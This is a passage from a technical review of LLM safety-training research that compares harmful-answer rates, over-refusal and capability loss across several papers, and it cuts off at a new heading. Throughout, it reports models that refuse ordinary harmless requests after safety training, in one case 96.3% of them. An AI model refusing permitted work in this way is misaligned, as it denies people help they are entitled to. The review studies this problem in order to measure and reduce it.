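From this pool, Gupta and colleagues made four safety-trained versions of the model:

- **Hard** learned from the most difficult half of the prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers.
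- **Random** learned from a random half.
- **Hard-Mixed** and **Random-Mixed** learned from the same harmful prompts, alternating with harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as a long role-play that ends in an innocent request. These came with helpful answers.

A control version was trained on ordinary harmless prompts instead, to show what fine-tuning does by itself. The last column of the table gives results on two separate sets of harmless prompts that look like attacks.

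| Version (8B model) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Plain harmless prompts refused | Attack-like harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5% | 4.5% | 22.4% and 20.2% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% and 28.4% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 32.0% | 83.8% and 80.4% |
| Random | 3.1% | 35.7% | 78.6% and 74.3% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 14.3% | 49.0% and 51.2% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 16.7% | 30.0% and 39.8% |

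Safety training without harmless examples cut harmful answers from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. The control version refused only 0.2 percentage points more of these prompts than the starting model, so the harmful training prompts, not fine-tuning in general, caused the increase. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack. The results on plain prompts suggest that it had also learned to refuse some requests that did not look like attacks.

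Mixing in harmless examples reduced refusals of plain harmless prompts to between 14% and 17%, still more than three times the starting model's rate. It also raised the rate of harmful answers by 3.0 points for the Hard version and 4.8 points for the Random version.

The pattern was similar on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Safety training cut its harmful answers from 20.1% to about 1% and raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 5.1% to as much as 55.1%. With mixing, those refusals fell to between 14% and 19%, and harmful answers rose to between 3.4% and 6.8%.

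The experiment used one seed and one model family, so the smaller gaps in the table may be chance. The paper is also a little too favourable to mixing. It describes the rates of harmful answers on all three safety tests as still well below the starting model's, but on WildGuardMix the larger Random-Mixed model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of prompts and the starting model to 3.2%. The rise in over-refusal is much too large for either problem to explain.

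If the paper had reported only harmful answers, Hard would clearly have ranked first and mixing would have looked like a mistake. Gupta and colleagues reject that ranking because a model that refuses everything would top it. They call the mixed versions' trade-offs "strictly better", which goes too far, because the unmixed versions give fewer harmful answers. The better choice depends on how much each kind of error matters and how often it would occur.

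### From rates to numbers of requests

Suppose that 1% of the requests a service receives are harmful. This share is invented. Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 would be harmful and 99,000 harmless, and the expected numbers of errors would be:

- **Harmful answers** = 1,000 × harmful-answer rate
- **Harmless requests refused** = 99,000 × over-refusal rate

The Hard and Hard-Mixed versions of the 8B model are well matched because they trained on the same harmful prompts in the same order. The table uses their rates on WildJailbreak and on plain harmless prompts.

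| Per 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 115 | 4,455 |
| Hard | 21 | 31,680 |
| Hard-Mixed | 51 | 14,157 |

Hard-Mixed gives 30 more harmful answers than Hard and refuses 17,523 fewer harmless requests, or about 584 fewer refusals for each additional harmful answer. If 10% of requests were harmful and both models kept the same rates, Hard-Mixed would give 300 more harmful answers and refuse 15,930 fewer harmless requests, or about 53 fewer refusals for each additional harmful answer.

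Youden's J gives a percentage point of over-refusal the same weight as a percentage point of harmful answers. If 1% of requests are harmful, then in every 100,000 requests, a point of over-refusal is 990 refusals and a point of harmful answers is ten answers. But one harmful answer may matter far more than hundreds of refusals if it gives real help with a weapon, and far less if it is a rude joke. A developer has to make that judgement, and needs both rates to do so.

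The counts show how the rates scale, but they are not a forecast. The requests in WildJailbreak are disguised, while many people with a harmful request would ask openly, and models refuse open requests more reliably. But a determined attacker can keep trying until something works. The harmless prompts also come from a research dataset, and models may refuse everyday requests at a different rate. In the experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the undefended Llama model refused everyday requests a third as often as XSTest prompts, but with PPL it refused them more than twice as often. To make a forecast, a service would have to label a sample of its own traffic.

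### When over-refusal tests disagree

The main weakness of over-refusal tests is that a model's refusal rate can vary widely from one prompt set to another. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four sets. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 1.56% of those in XSTest. The second figure may be too low, because the paper's XSTest rates all correspond to whole numbers of refusals out of 450, the size of the full set including its harmful prompts. Out of the 250 harmless prompts alone, Airavata's rate would be 2.8%, still far below 40.70%. Other models, such as the European model Teuken, refused more on XSTest (11.11%) than on OR-Bench (4.62%).

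Part of the reason is that the sets contain different kinds of prompt. Yuan and colleagues built a set of 340 harmless prompts in 12 types. One model, Qwen2-VL, answered every request for a definition, but it refused 48% of the questions about historical events and 48% of those about the private details of fictional characters. A set with more definitions in it would have made the model look better. (The paper gives Qwen2-VL's overall refusal rate as about 27% in a table and 57.2% in the text, and the results by type fit the table.)

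Some of the prompts are not clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues cite one from OR-Bench that asks how to write an email resembling a phishing attempt, to understand the warning signs. Either a teacher or a fraudster might ask this. Companies can reasonably have different rules for such requests, so a refusal may be the intended behaviour. XSTest has fewer unclear cases, but it is so small that modest changes are hard to detect.

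Rewording a request can change whether a model refuses it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 prompts by rewording 2,000 requests several times each. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but by the paper's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure is partly based on each model's internal probabilities, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. Some of the refusals may also be defensible, because the set contains only prompts that safety classifiers rated as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

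The choice of judge matters less for measuring over-refusal than for measuring harmful answers, because it is much easier to agree on whether a model refused than on whether its answer was dangerous. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label the same answers, the over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990. For harmful answers to harmful prompts, the correlation was only 0.356.

A low over-refusal rate isn't a sufficient goal either. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of reducing over-refusal without retraining, and all of them also increased compliance with harmful prompts. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, a method that reduces the model's attention to alarming words cut refusals of harmless prompts from 13.2% to 3.6%, but compliance with harmful ones rose from 28.5% to 44.0%, so J fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Rephrasing the prompt cut refusals of harmless prompts slightly more, to 2.5%,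 and raised compliance with harmful ones only to 32.0%, so J rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

### Is over-refusal the price of safety?

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful answers across their 21 models, so one rate could not be used to estimate the other. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%), while Airavata had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). However, the OR-Bench paper found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts in its own comparison of 32 models.

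A larger study helps explain how both could be right. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models plan the actions of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions (for example, to ignore an emergency alarm) and 270 harmless rewrites of them. On average, the models broke medical ethics rules in response to 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Across models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.099, which is indistinguishable from zero.

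Within a single family of models, however, the correlation was −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models, so the versions that broke fewer rules tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Seven models is a small group, and Nakao and Takemoto describe their analyses as exploratory. But a plausible reason for the contrast is that models from different companies vary in age, size and training, and a newer model may be better than an older one at both tasks. Such differences can hide a trade-off that appears when the models are otherwise similar.

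Research on defences usually compares a model with a modified version of itself, which is much closer to the comparison within a family. The lack of a correlation across 72 models is good evidence that a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. Researchers still have to measure whether a particular defence changes refusals, because the result across models is poor evidence that it doesn't.

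An average over several models can hide a large rise in over-refusal in one of them. Nakao and Takemoto extended the prompts of the 17 least safe models with a short reminder to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and over-refusal did not change significantly across the group. But in one model, the medical model MedGemma 4B, over-refusal rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

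## Loss of capability and the choice of capability test

Averages can hide losses of capability too. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave safety training to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy on five capability tests hardly changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its accuracy on one of them, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those percentages fit 66 and 56 solved problems out of 166, so the fall could be chance. Even so, whether the method seems to reduce capability depends on which of the five tests a reader looks at.

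### Why capability tests disagree

Papers on safety-preserving fine-tuning usually measure accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning raises this accuracy, so a defence can remove half of the gain and the model will still score well above its starting point.

General knowledge tests such as MMLU are multiple choice, so the model only has to pick the right letter. The facts come from pre-training, and a short round of fine-tuning probably erases few of them. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the model can still do work that takes many steps as well as it did before.

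Hard reasoning tests, such as AIME (a mathematics competition for school students) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), require many steps of reasoning, and small losses build up over a long solution. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will complete a 50-step solution correctly 60.5% of the time. If safety training lowers its accuracy on each step to 98%, it will complete only 36.4% of such solutions, although its accuracy on one-step questions has fallen by only one percentage point. These figures are invented, and real models catch some of their own errors. The drawback of hard tests is that they are often small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

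### How SafeLoRA changes a fine-tuned model

SafeLoRA is a safety-preserving method that edits the model after fine-tuning has finished. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of a model. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the chat version has also had training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. For each layer, they subtract one table of weights from the other:

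V = W_chat − W_base

V records the directions in which the developer's training moved the weights. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning then produces an update ΔW for the layer, and SafeLoRA computes a second version of that update, which keeps mainly to the directions in V:

projected update = CΔW, where C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. SafeLoRA compares ΔW with CΔW using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity in a layer is below a threshold τ, SafeLoRA replaces that layer's update with the projected update CΔW, and otherwise it keeps the original.

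Raising the threshold τ projects more layers, which removes more of what the model learned from the user's data. Hsu and colleagues found a good balance between safety and capability with about 11% of the layers projected for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 35% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tuned τ between 0.1 and 1.0 when testing SafeLoRA.

The original evidence that SafeLoRA sacrifices little capability included a test on dialogue summaries. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed into the data. SafeLoRA cut the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summaries' ROUGE-1 score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a summary that gets the facts wrong can still score well. The test also used only 200 summaries.

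In another experiment, the SafeLoRA paper fine-tuned the model on harmful examples alone and then projected every layer. The resulting model scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.31 for the starting model. This is a poor test of lost capability, because the data taught nothing useful that SafeLoRA could have removed, and undoing the fine-tuning completely would also have scored 6.31.

### Re-measuring SafeLoRA

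In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that research on fine-tuning and safety uses seemingly arbitrary training settings. In practice, people keep the settings that do best on their task. The team therefore chose checkpoints by task accuracy and then measured their safety.

They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion, on five datasets. Four of the datasets have answers a program can check: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth, Alpaca, has no standard accuracy measure. For each pair of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data,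 which gave 20 checkpoints per pair and 400 in all.

Every checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful prompts: 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 440 from SORRY-Bench, 200 from XSTest, and 500 that GPT-4o had selected from BeaverTails as clearly harmful in intent ("BeaverTails-Intent"). Llama Guard 3 classified answers as harmful or not, and SORRY-Bench's classifier detected whether the model had complied.

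The table shows four of the 16 pairs of model and checkable task, with task accuracy first and then the harmful-answer rate according to Llama Guard 3.

| Model and task | Starting model | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.07% / 5.11% | 74.07% / 3.62% | 69.93% / 6.72% | 67.73% / 3.29% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94% / 5.11% | 68.46% / 6.93% | 67.78% / 3.18% | 49.73% / 2.50% |
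| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.70% / 27.01% | 72.78% / 8.46% | 79.08% / 6.94% | 78.09% / 6.59% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.73% / 6.80% | 77.73% / 5.71% | 75.93% / 9.74% | 67.80% / 6.57% |

On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint of Llama-8B was worse than plain LoRA on both counts: it was 4.1 points less accurate and gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. The safest checkpoint gave up 6.3 points of accuracy to reduce harmful answers by a third of a point, or about six prompts in 1,840. (The paper's text mentions losses of nearly 10% and 8% on Science10k, which fit Llama-1B rather than Llama-8B.)

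The choice of checkpoint matters even more for Llama-8B on GSM8K. At the most accurate checkpoint, SafeLoRA halved the harmful-answer rate and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. At the safest, it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, most of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. The two checkpoints differ by only about a dozen harmful answers.

For Qwen-4B on GSM8K, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety however the checkpoint was chosen. One possible reason is that GSM8K's short human-written solutions partly replaced a better way of reasoning that Qwen already had, and SafeLoRA's projection restored some of it.

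Across the 16 pairs, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had a lower harmful-answer rate than LoRA in 15 and lower accuracy in 13. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was safer than LoRA in 11 pairs and less accurate in 11, though some of these gaps are a fraction of a point and would need a statistical test to tell from chance. The comparison also slightly favours SafeLoRA on safety, because its safest checkpoint was selected from many using the same prompts that produced the published harmful-answer rate, while LoRA's checkpoint was selected for accuracy alone. A column for the safest LoRA checkpoint would show how much of SafeLoRA's safety gain came from checkpoint selection.

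Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They used the 200 harmful prompts from XSTest but not its 250 harmless ones, so SafeLoRA's safer checkpoints may simply refuse more often. They also tested each model only on the task it had just learned.

### When task accuracy rises and the model gets worse

Task accuracy partly measures whether the model answers in the expected format. Before fine-tuning, Llama-1B scored 19.28% on ARC, where most questions have four options and guessing would give about 25%. Its answers must often have been in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. After fine-tuning it scored 68.64%, and some of that gain probably came only from learning to reply with one letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format may have lowered some scores.

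That habit can spread to other tasks. Some models fine-tuned on ARC or BoolQ also answered the safety prompts with a single letter or word. Asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, Llama-8B fine-tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3 labelled the reply unsafe. It also labelled many one-letter answers unsafe, although a single letter gives no help in committing a crime.

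These errors make some of the paper's harmful-answer rates hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on ARC, Qwen-4B's rate was 48.74% with LoRA and 5.75% with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint. SafeLoRA also reduced the one-letter problem, so much of the apparent safety gain may come from the model writing sentences that the judge could assess. Plain LoRA raised accuracy on ARC, the only capability test used, from 78.15% to 86.89%, even though the model could no longer hold a conversation.

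Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a reference language model, here the small model GPT-2, and it rises when answers stop reading like normal language.

Even when answers were coherent, whether fine-tuning seemed to make a model more or less safe could depend on the prompts. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, with Llama Guard 3 judging both. Safety also varied with the length of training. It generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, so a paper that stops after one pass may test its defence when plain fine-tuning looks most dangerous.

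### The cost to reasoning models

Reasoning models show larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two kinds of example. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about a harmful request before refusing. In DirectRefusal, which they made, the reasoning is always the same short sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The test used 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

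| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| Starting model (s1.1-32B) | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it halved average accuracy and left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. A model trained a few thousand times to reason in one sentence may well reason too briefly about a maths problem.

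The capability loss from SafeChain is less certain. The largest drop, ten points on AIME, amounts to three problems. The smallest, 4.2 points on MATH500, is the best supported because that test has 500 problems. If the scores are treated as independent samples, it is the only one of the three drops that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models. On one built by DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the score by one point, or two questions out of 198, and lowered the harmful-answer rate from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO, it lowered the score by eight points and did not reduce the harmful-answer rate, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points.

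DirectRefusal's near-perfect safety score may overstate how safe it makes the model, because its training prompts come from the same BeaverTails collection as the test prompts. The study did not test for over-refusal, and it used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Huang and colleagues say their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers that it generates itself.

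### Methods meant to lower the tax

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain had reduced the DeepSeek model's capability so little because a related DeepSeek model wrote the examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a method. Before safety training, the model rewrites the reasoning and the refusals in its own words. A filter then replaces rewrites that are rambling or include comments on the task with the original text. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B. The last column is the share of 250 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak that the model answered safely.

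| Model | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.9% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| DirectRefusal, original text | 25.8% | 10.2% | 26.6% | 11.5% | 18.5% | 98.8% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 20.1% | 48.7% | 91.2% |

The 30.2-point improvement in the abstract is relative to training on the original text. The model trained on the rewritten examples still scores 9.1 points below the starting model. This loss differs across the four tests. It is two points, or four questions, on GPQA and nearly 16 points on MATH500. A paper that used only GPQA could have reported that the loss was gone.

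With another safety dataset, STAR-1, rewriting raised the average from 40.7% to 44.1% but lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 11.0% to 7.6%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that scores below 10% is probably failing to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refuses or reaches the 5,000-token output limit. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish such failures from lost knowledge.

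Xie and colleagues found no loss of average capability when they trained on the rewritten examples with a low-rank method instead of changing every weight. Average accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting model's, and the safety average rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. This suggests that safety training can cause very little loss of capability on these four tests. The matching control is odd, however, because the low-rank model trained on the original text has exactly the same scores as the starting model on all three refusal tests. Either that training run had almost no effect or someone copied the numbers.

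Xie and colleagues also tested over-refusal with XSTest. The starting model refused none of the harmless prompts, and the model trained on DirectRefusal refused half of them. Training on just ten examples from each dataset raised refusals to between 48% and 70%. But the table lists models by dataset and appears to cover only those trained on the original text, so the proposed method's over-refusal rate is unknown.

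SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is the model's average score on a set of reasoning problems, θ₀ is the starting model's weights and θ is the weights after safety training. At each training step, they calculate the direction that would improve safety, s, and the direction that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨s, r⟩ is negative, they remove the conflicting part of s:

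s′ = s − (⟨s, r⟩ ÷ ‖r‖²) r

The adjusted direction s′ is at right angles to r, so a very small step along it leaves reasoning unchanged. Real steps are larger and can cause some loss, which the paper's proof bounds by a sum that grows with the square of the step size. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of problem used to calculate r. Because the model practises reasoning during the same training, T can be zero when that practice has made up for harm done by the safety part.

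Removing the projection step lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, where the difference amounts to two problems. The evidence that the projection itself matters is therefore weak, although the full method kept capability close to the starting model's on most tests. With the 14-billion-weight model, the average over the five tests rose by half a point, but MMLU fell by three points.

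Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal on three sets of harmless prompts. The 7-billion-weight starting model refused 4.7% of them on average. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%, and a version that also trained on harmless prompts brought it down to 22.3%. The paper's main safety scores match those of the version that refuses 47.7%, and another table lists the same safety scores beside the maths and programming results. The version that refuses less is also slightly less safe (96.0% against 99.0%), and the main text reports no capability results for it. The abstract therefore seems to combine results from two different models when it reports top safety, lower over-refusal and intact reasoning.

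*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to decide whether a request is safe before they start reasoning, and reports reasoning performance comparable to that of the original models.

### When theory makes a trade-off unavoidable

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two ways of fine-tuning a model on a task while protecting its safety. One adds safety examples to the task data and minimises

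task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets how much weight safety gets. The capability gap G_f is the model's task loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach, and the safety gap G_s is the same quantity for the original safety data.

The analysis rests on two assumptions. The model's log-probabilities are bounded, so it never treats an answer as impossible. The model is also flexible enough to reproduce the desired answers to both the task prompts and the safety prompts. Chen and colleagues then prove that

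G_f ≤ λ Σ D̂(x) · KL(μ̂(x) ‖ μ_f(x))

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D̂(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, μ̂(x) and μ_f(x) are the answers that the safety data and the task data call for, and KL is a measure of how much those answers differ. For safety, they prove that

G_s = O(1/λ) + O(‖D̂ − D_s‖) + O(E‖μ_s − μ̂‖) + O(E[KL(μ_s ‖ μ̂)])

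D_s and μ_s are the prompts and answers from the original safety training, and E is an average over those prompts. Outsiders usually don't have this data. The safety gap shrinks as λ grows and as the substitute safety data becomes more like the original.

The other strategy uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the safe model θ_s. Here the assumptions are that the safety loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and that the slope of the task loss changes gradually, at a rate limited by L′. The results are

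G_s(θ) ≤ G_s(θ_s) + Lε

G_f(θ) ≤ G_f(θ_s) − ‖g‖² ÷ 2L′

where g is the slope of the task loss at θ_s. The proof of the last line takes a step of length ‖g‖ ÷ L′, so it needs ε to be at least that large. With a tighter limit the model may learn less than the formula promises.

Despite the paper's title, these results don't prove that a trade-off must occur. They are all upper bounds on how bad the outcome can be, and proving that some loss is inevitable would require a lower bound. If the safety prompts and the task prompts never overlap, the first bound is zero, so safety causes no loss of capability. A conflict is certain only when safety and the task require different answers to the same prompt, since no model can match both.

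The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a flexible model. This assumption rules out any interference between learning to refuse and the weights a model uses for mathematics, though the DirectRefusal results suggest that this kind of interference occurs. Those results don't contradict the theorem, because Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone instead of mixing it with task data. But they do show that a model can lose a lot of accuracy on prompts that look nothing like the safety examples.

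The theory doesn't cover over-refusal either, because harmless prompts outside the task appear in neither dataset. Chen and colleagues used Orca, a collection of general instructions, as the "safety" data for Llama-2-7B, and they measured loss rather than refusals or harmful answers. As predicted, the capability gap was smallest for programming data, which overlaps least with Orca. This result supports the overlap explanation, but that explanation would apply equally to any two skills.

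### Safety scores that track capability

Capability can also distort the safety side of the comparison, because some safety scores rise when models get better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on a dozen ordinary tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking matched their capability ranking, on a scale from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

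Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests everyday moral judgement, 81.2% for TruthfulQA and 78.7% for MT-Bench, compared with an average of 67.5% for ordinary capability tests. On three tests of resistance to attacks, the correlation was between −28.4% and −42.8%, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

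This criticism affects papers' secondary tests more than their measurements of harmful answers, which are the main focus of most papers on defences. A rise in TruthfulQA scores, such as the one Hashemzadeh and colleagues reported, is closer to evidence about capability than about safety. As with over-refusal, a correlation across models can't show what a defence does to one of them. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They argue that it can be useful for comparing methods on one model but mostly reflects accuracy when used to compare models.

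*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link depends on the metric as well as the test. It examined R-Judge, in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

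F1 also rewards indiscriminate caution. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

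*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents behave unsafely, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Wang and colleagues found no stable trade-off between different kinds of safety. Among their first seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

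## Baselines, tuning and the claim of no difference

A safety or capability score shows a gain or a loss only when it is compared with a baseline. The usual baselines are the starting model, the same model after plain fine-tuning, a simple remedy and a rival defence. A result that looks excellent against one of these can look ordinary against another.

### One result against several baselines

In one experiment, Ham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 GSM8K problems with no harmful examples. With their defence, the model gave harmful answers to 8.7% of the harmful prompts and solved 76.0% of the test problems. The table compares this result with four baselines from the same paper.

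| Baseline | Harmful-answer rate | GSM8K accuracy | Change in harmful answers with the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.0% | 70.6% | −24.3 points |
| Starting model | 19.2% | 62.8% | −10.5 points |
| Lisa, a rival defence | 14.7% | 70.0% | −6.0 points |
| Safety examples added to the data | 7.9% | 70.4% | +0.8 points |

Comparing the defence with plain fine-tuning, which the user would otherwise get, measures the effect of the defence. The comparison with the starting model shows whether the user ends up with a less safe model than they began with, and the comparison with the simple remedy shows whether the new method is worth its extra complexity. Here the remedy was to add 100 safety examples to the 1,000 maths problems. It made the model about as safe as the new defence did, with a gap of 0.8 points that is no larger than the variation between seeds. The new defence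 was still 5.6 points more accurate.

The simple remedy, adding safety examples, did much worse when the user's data contained harmful examples. The harmful-answer rate was 19.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful and 66.3% when half was, while with the new defence it stayed near 8%. A developer who has checked the training data could reasonably choose the simple remedy, but a company that fine-tunes models on strangers' data would need something stronger.

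*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, cites a finding that a few safety examples can greatly improve safety without making the model less useful. The effect varies a lot, though. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, safety examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate only from 31.8% to about 20%. A paper therefore has to test this baseline on its own model and data, because a result from another paper is weak evidence of how strong it would be there.

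### How training settings move the baseline

Plain fine-tuning can also give very different results depending on its settings. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step. Gradient accumulation combines several batches before changing the weights, which has much the same effect as using a larger batch.

An appendix to Qi and colleagues' paper shows how much these settings matter. Llama-2-7b-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 0.3% before fine-tuning, and the appendix gives its rate after one pass through Alpaca.

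| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

A defence that brought the rate down to 15% would seem to remove two-thirds of the harmful answers compared with the worst of these settings, but almost none compared with the best. The appendix dates from 2023, but Fraser and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate affects safety.

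### Better settings instead of a defence

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety a developer could keep just by choosing better training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, starting from settings based on Qi and colleagues' work, then varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of passes through the data. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for longer. Otherwise, a model could have stayed safe simply because it had hardly changed.

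With the default settings, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 83 of AdvBench's 520 prompts (15.96%). With the best settings, it gave 24 harmful answers (4.62%), and its MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. The training used no safety data or special defence. On Alpaca, better settings reduced the rate of harmful answers from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

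These rates come from matching answers against a list of refusal phrases, so they have the weaknesses of that method. But GPT-4o also scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the average after training on Dolly fell from 1.59 to 1.34, so the improvement is not just a change in how the model words its refusals.

Kim and colleagues explain the result with a "safety basin", a region around the starting weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Large training steps can move the weights out of this region. To test this, they added random noise to the weights. At one noise level the model's safety had disappeared, while its MT-Bench score was declining only slowly. Careless training could therefore seriously damage safety without lowering a capability score much.

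The number of passes matters too, but its effect depends on the learning rate. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes made little difference. Kim and colleagues report that this holds when the learning rate is high, but that at a lower rate, longer training reduced harmful answers from 15.56% to 8.56%.

### Averaging the weights

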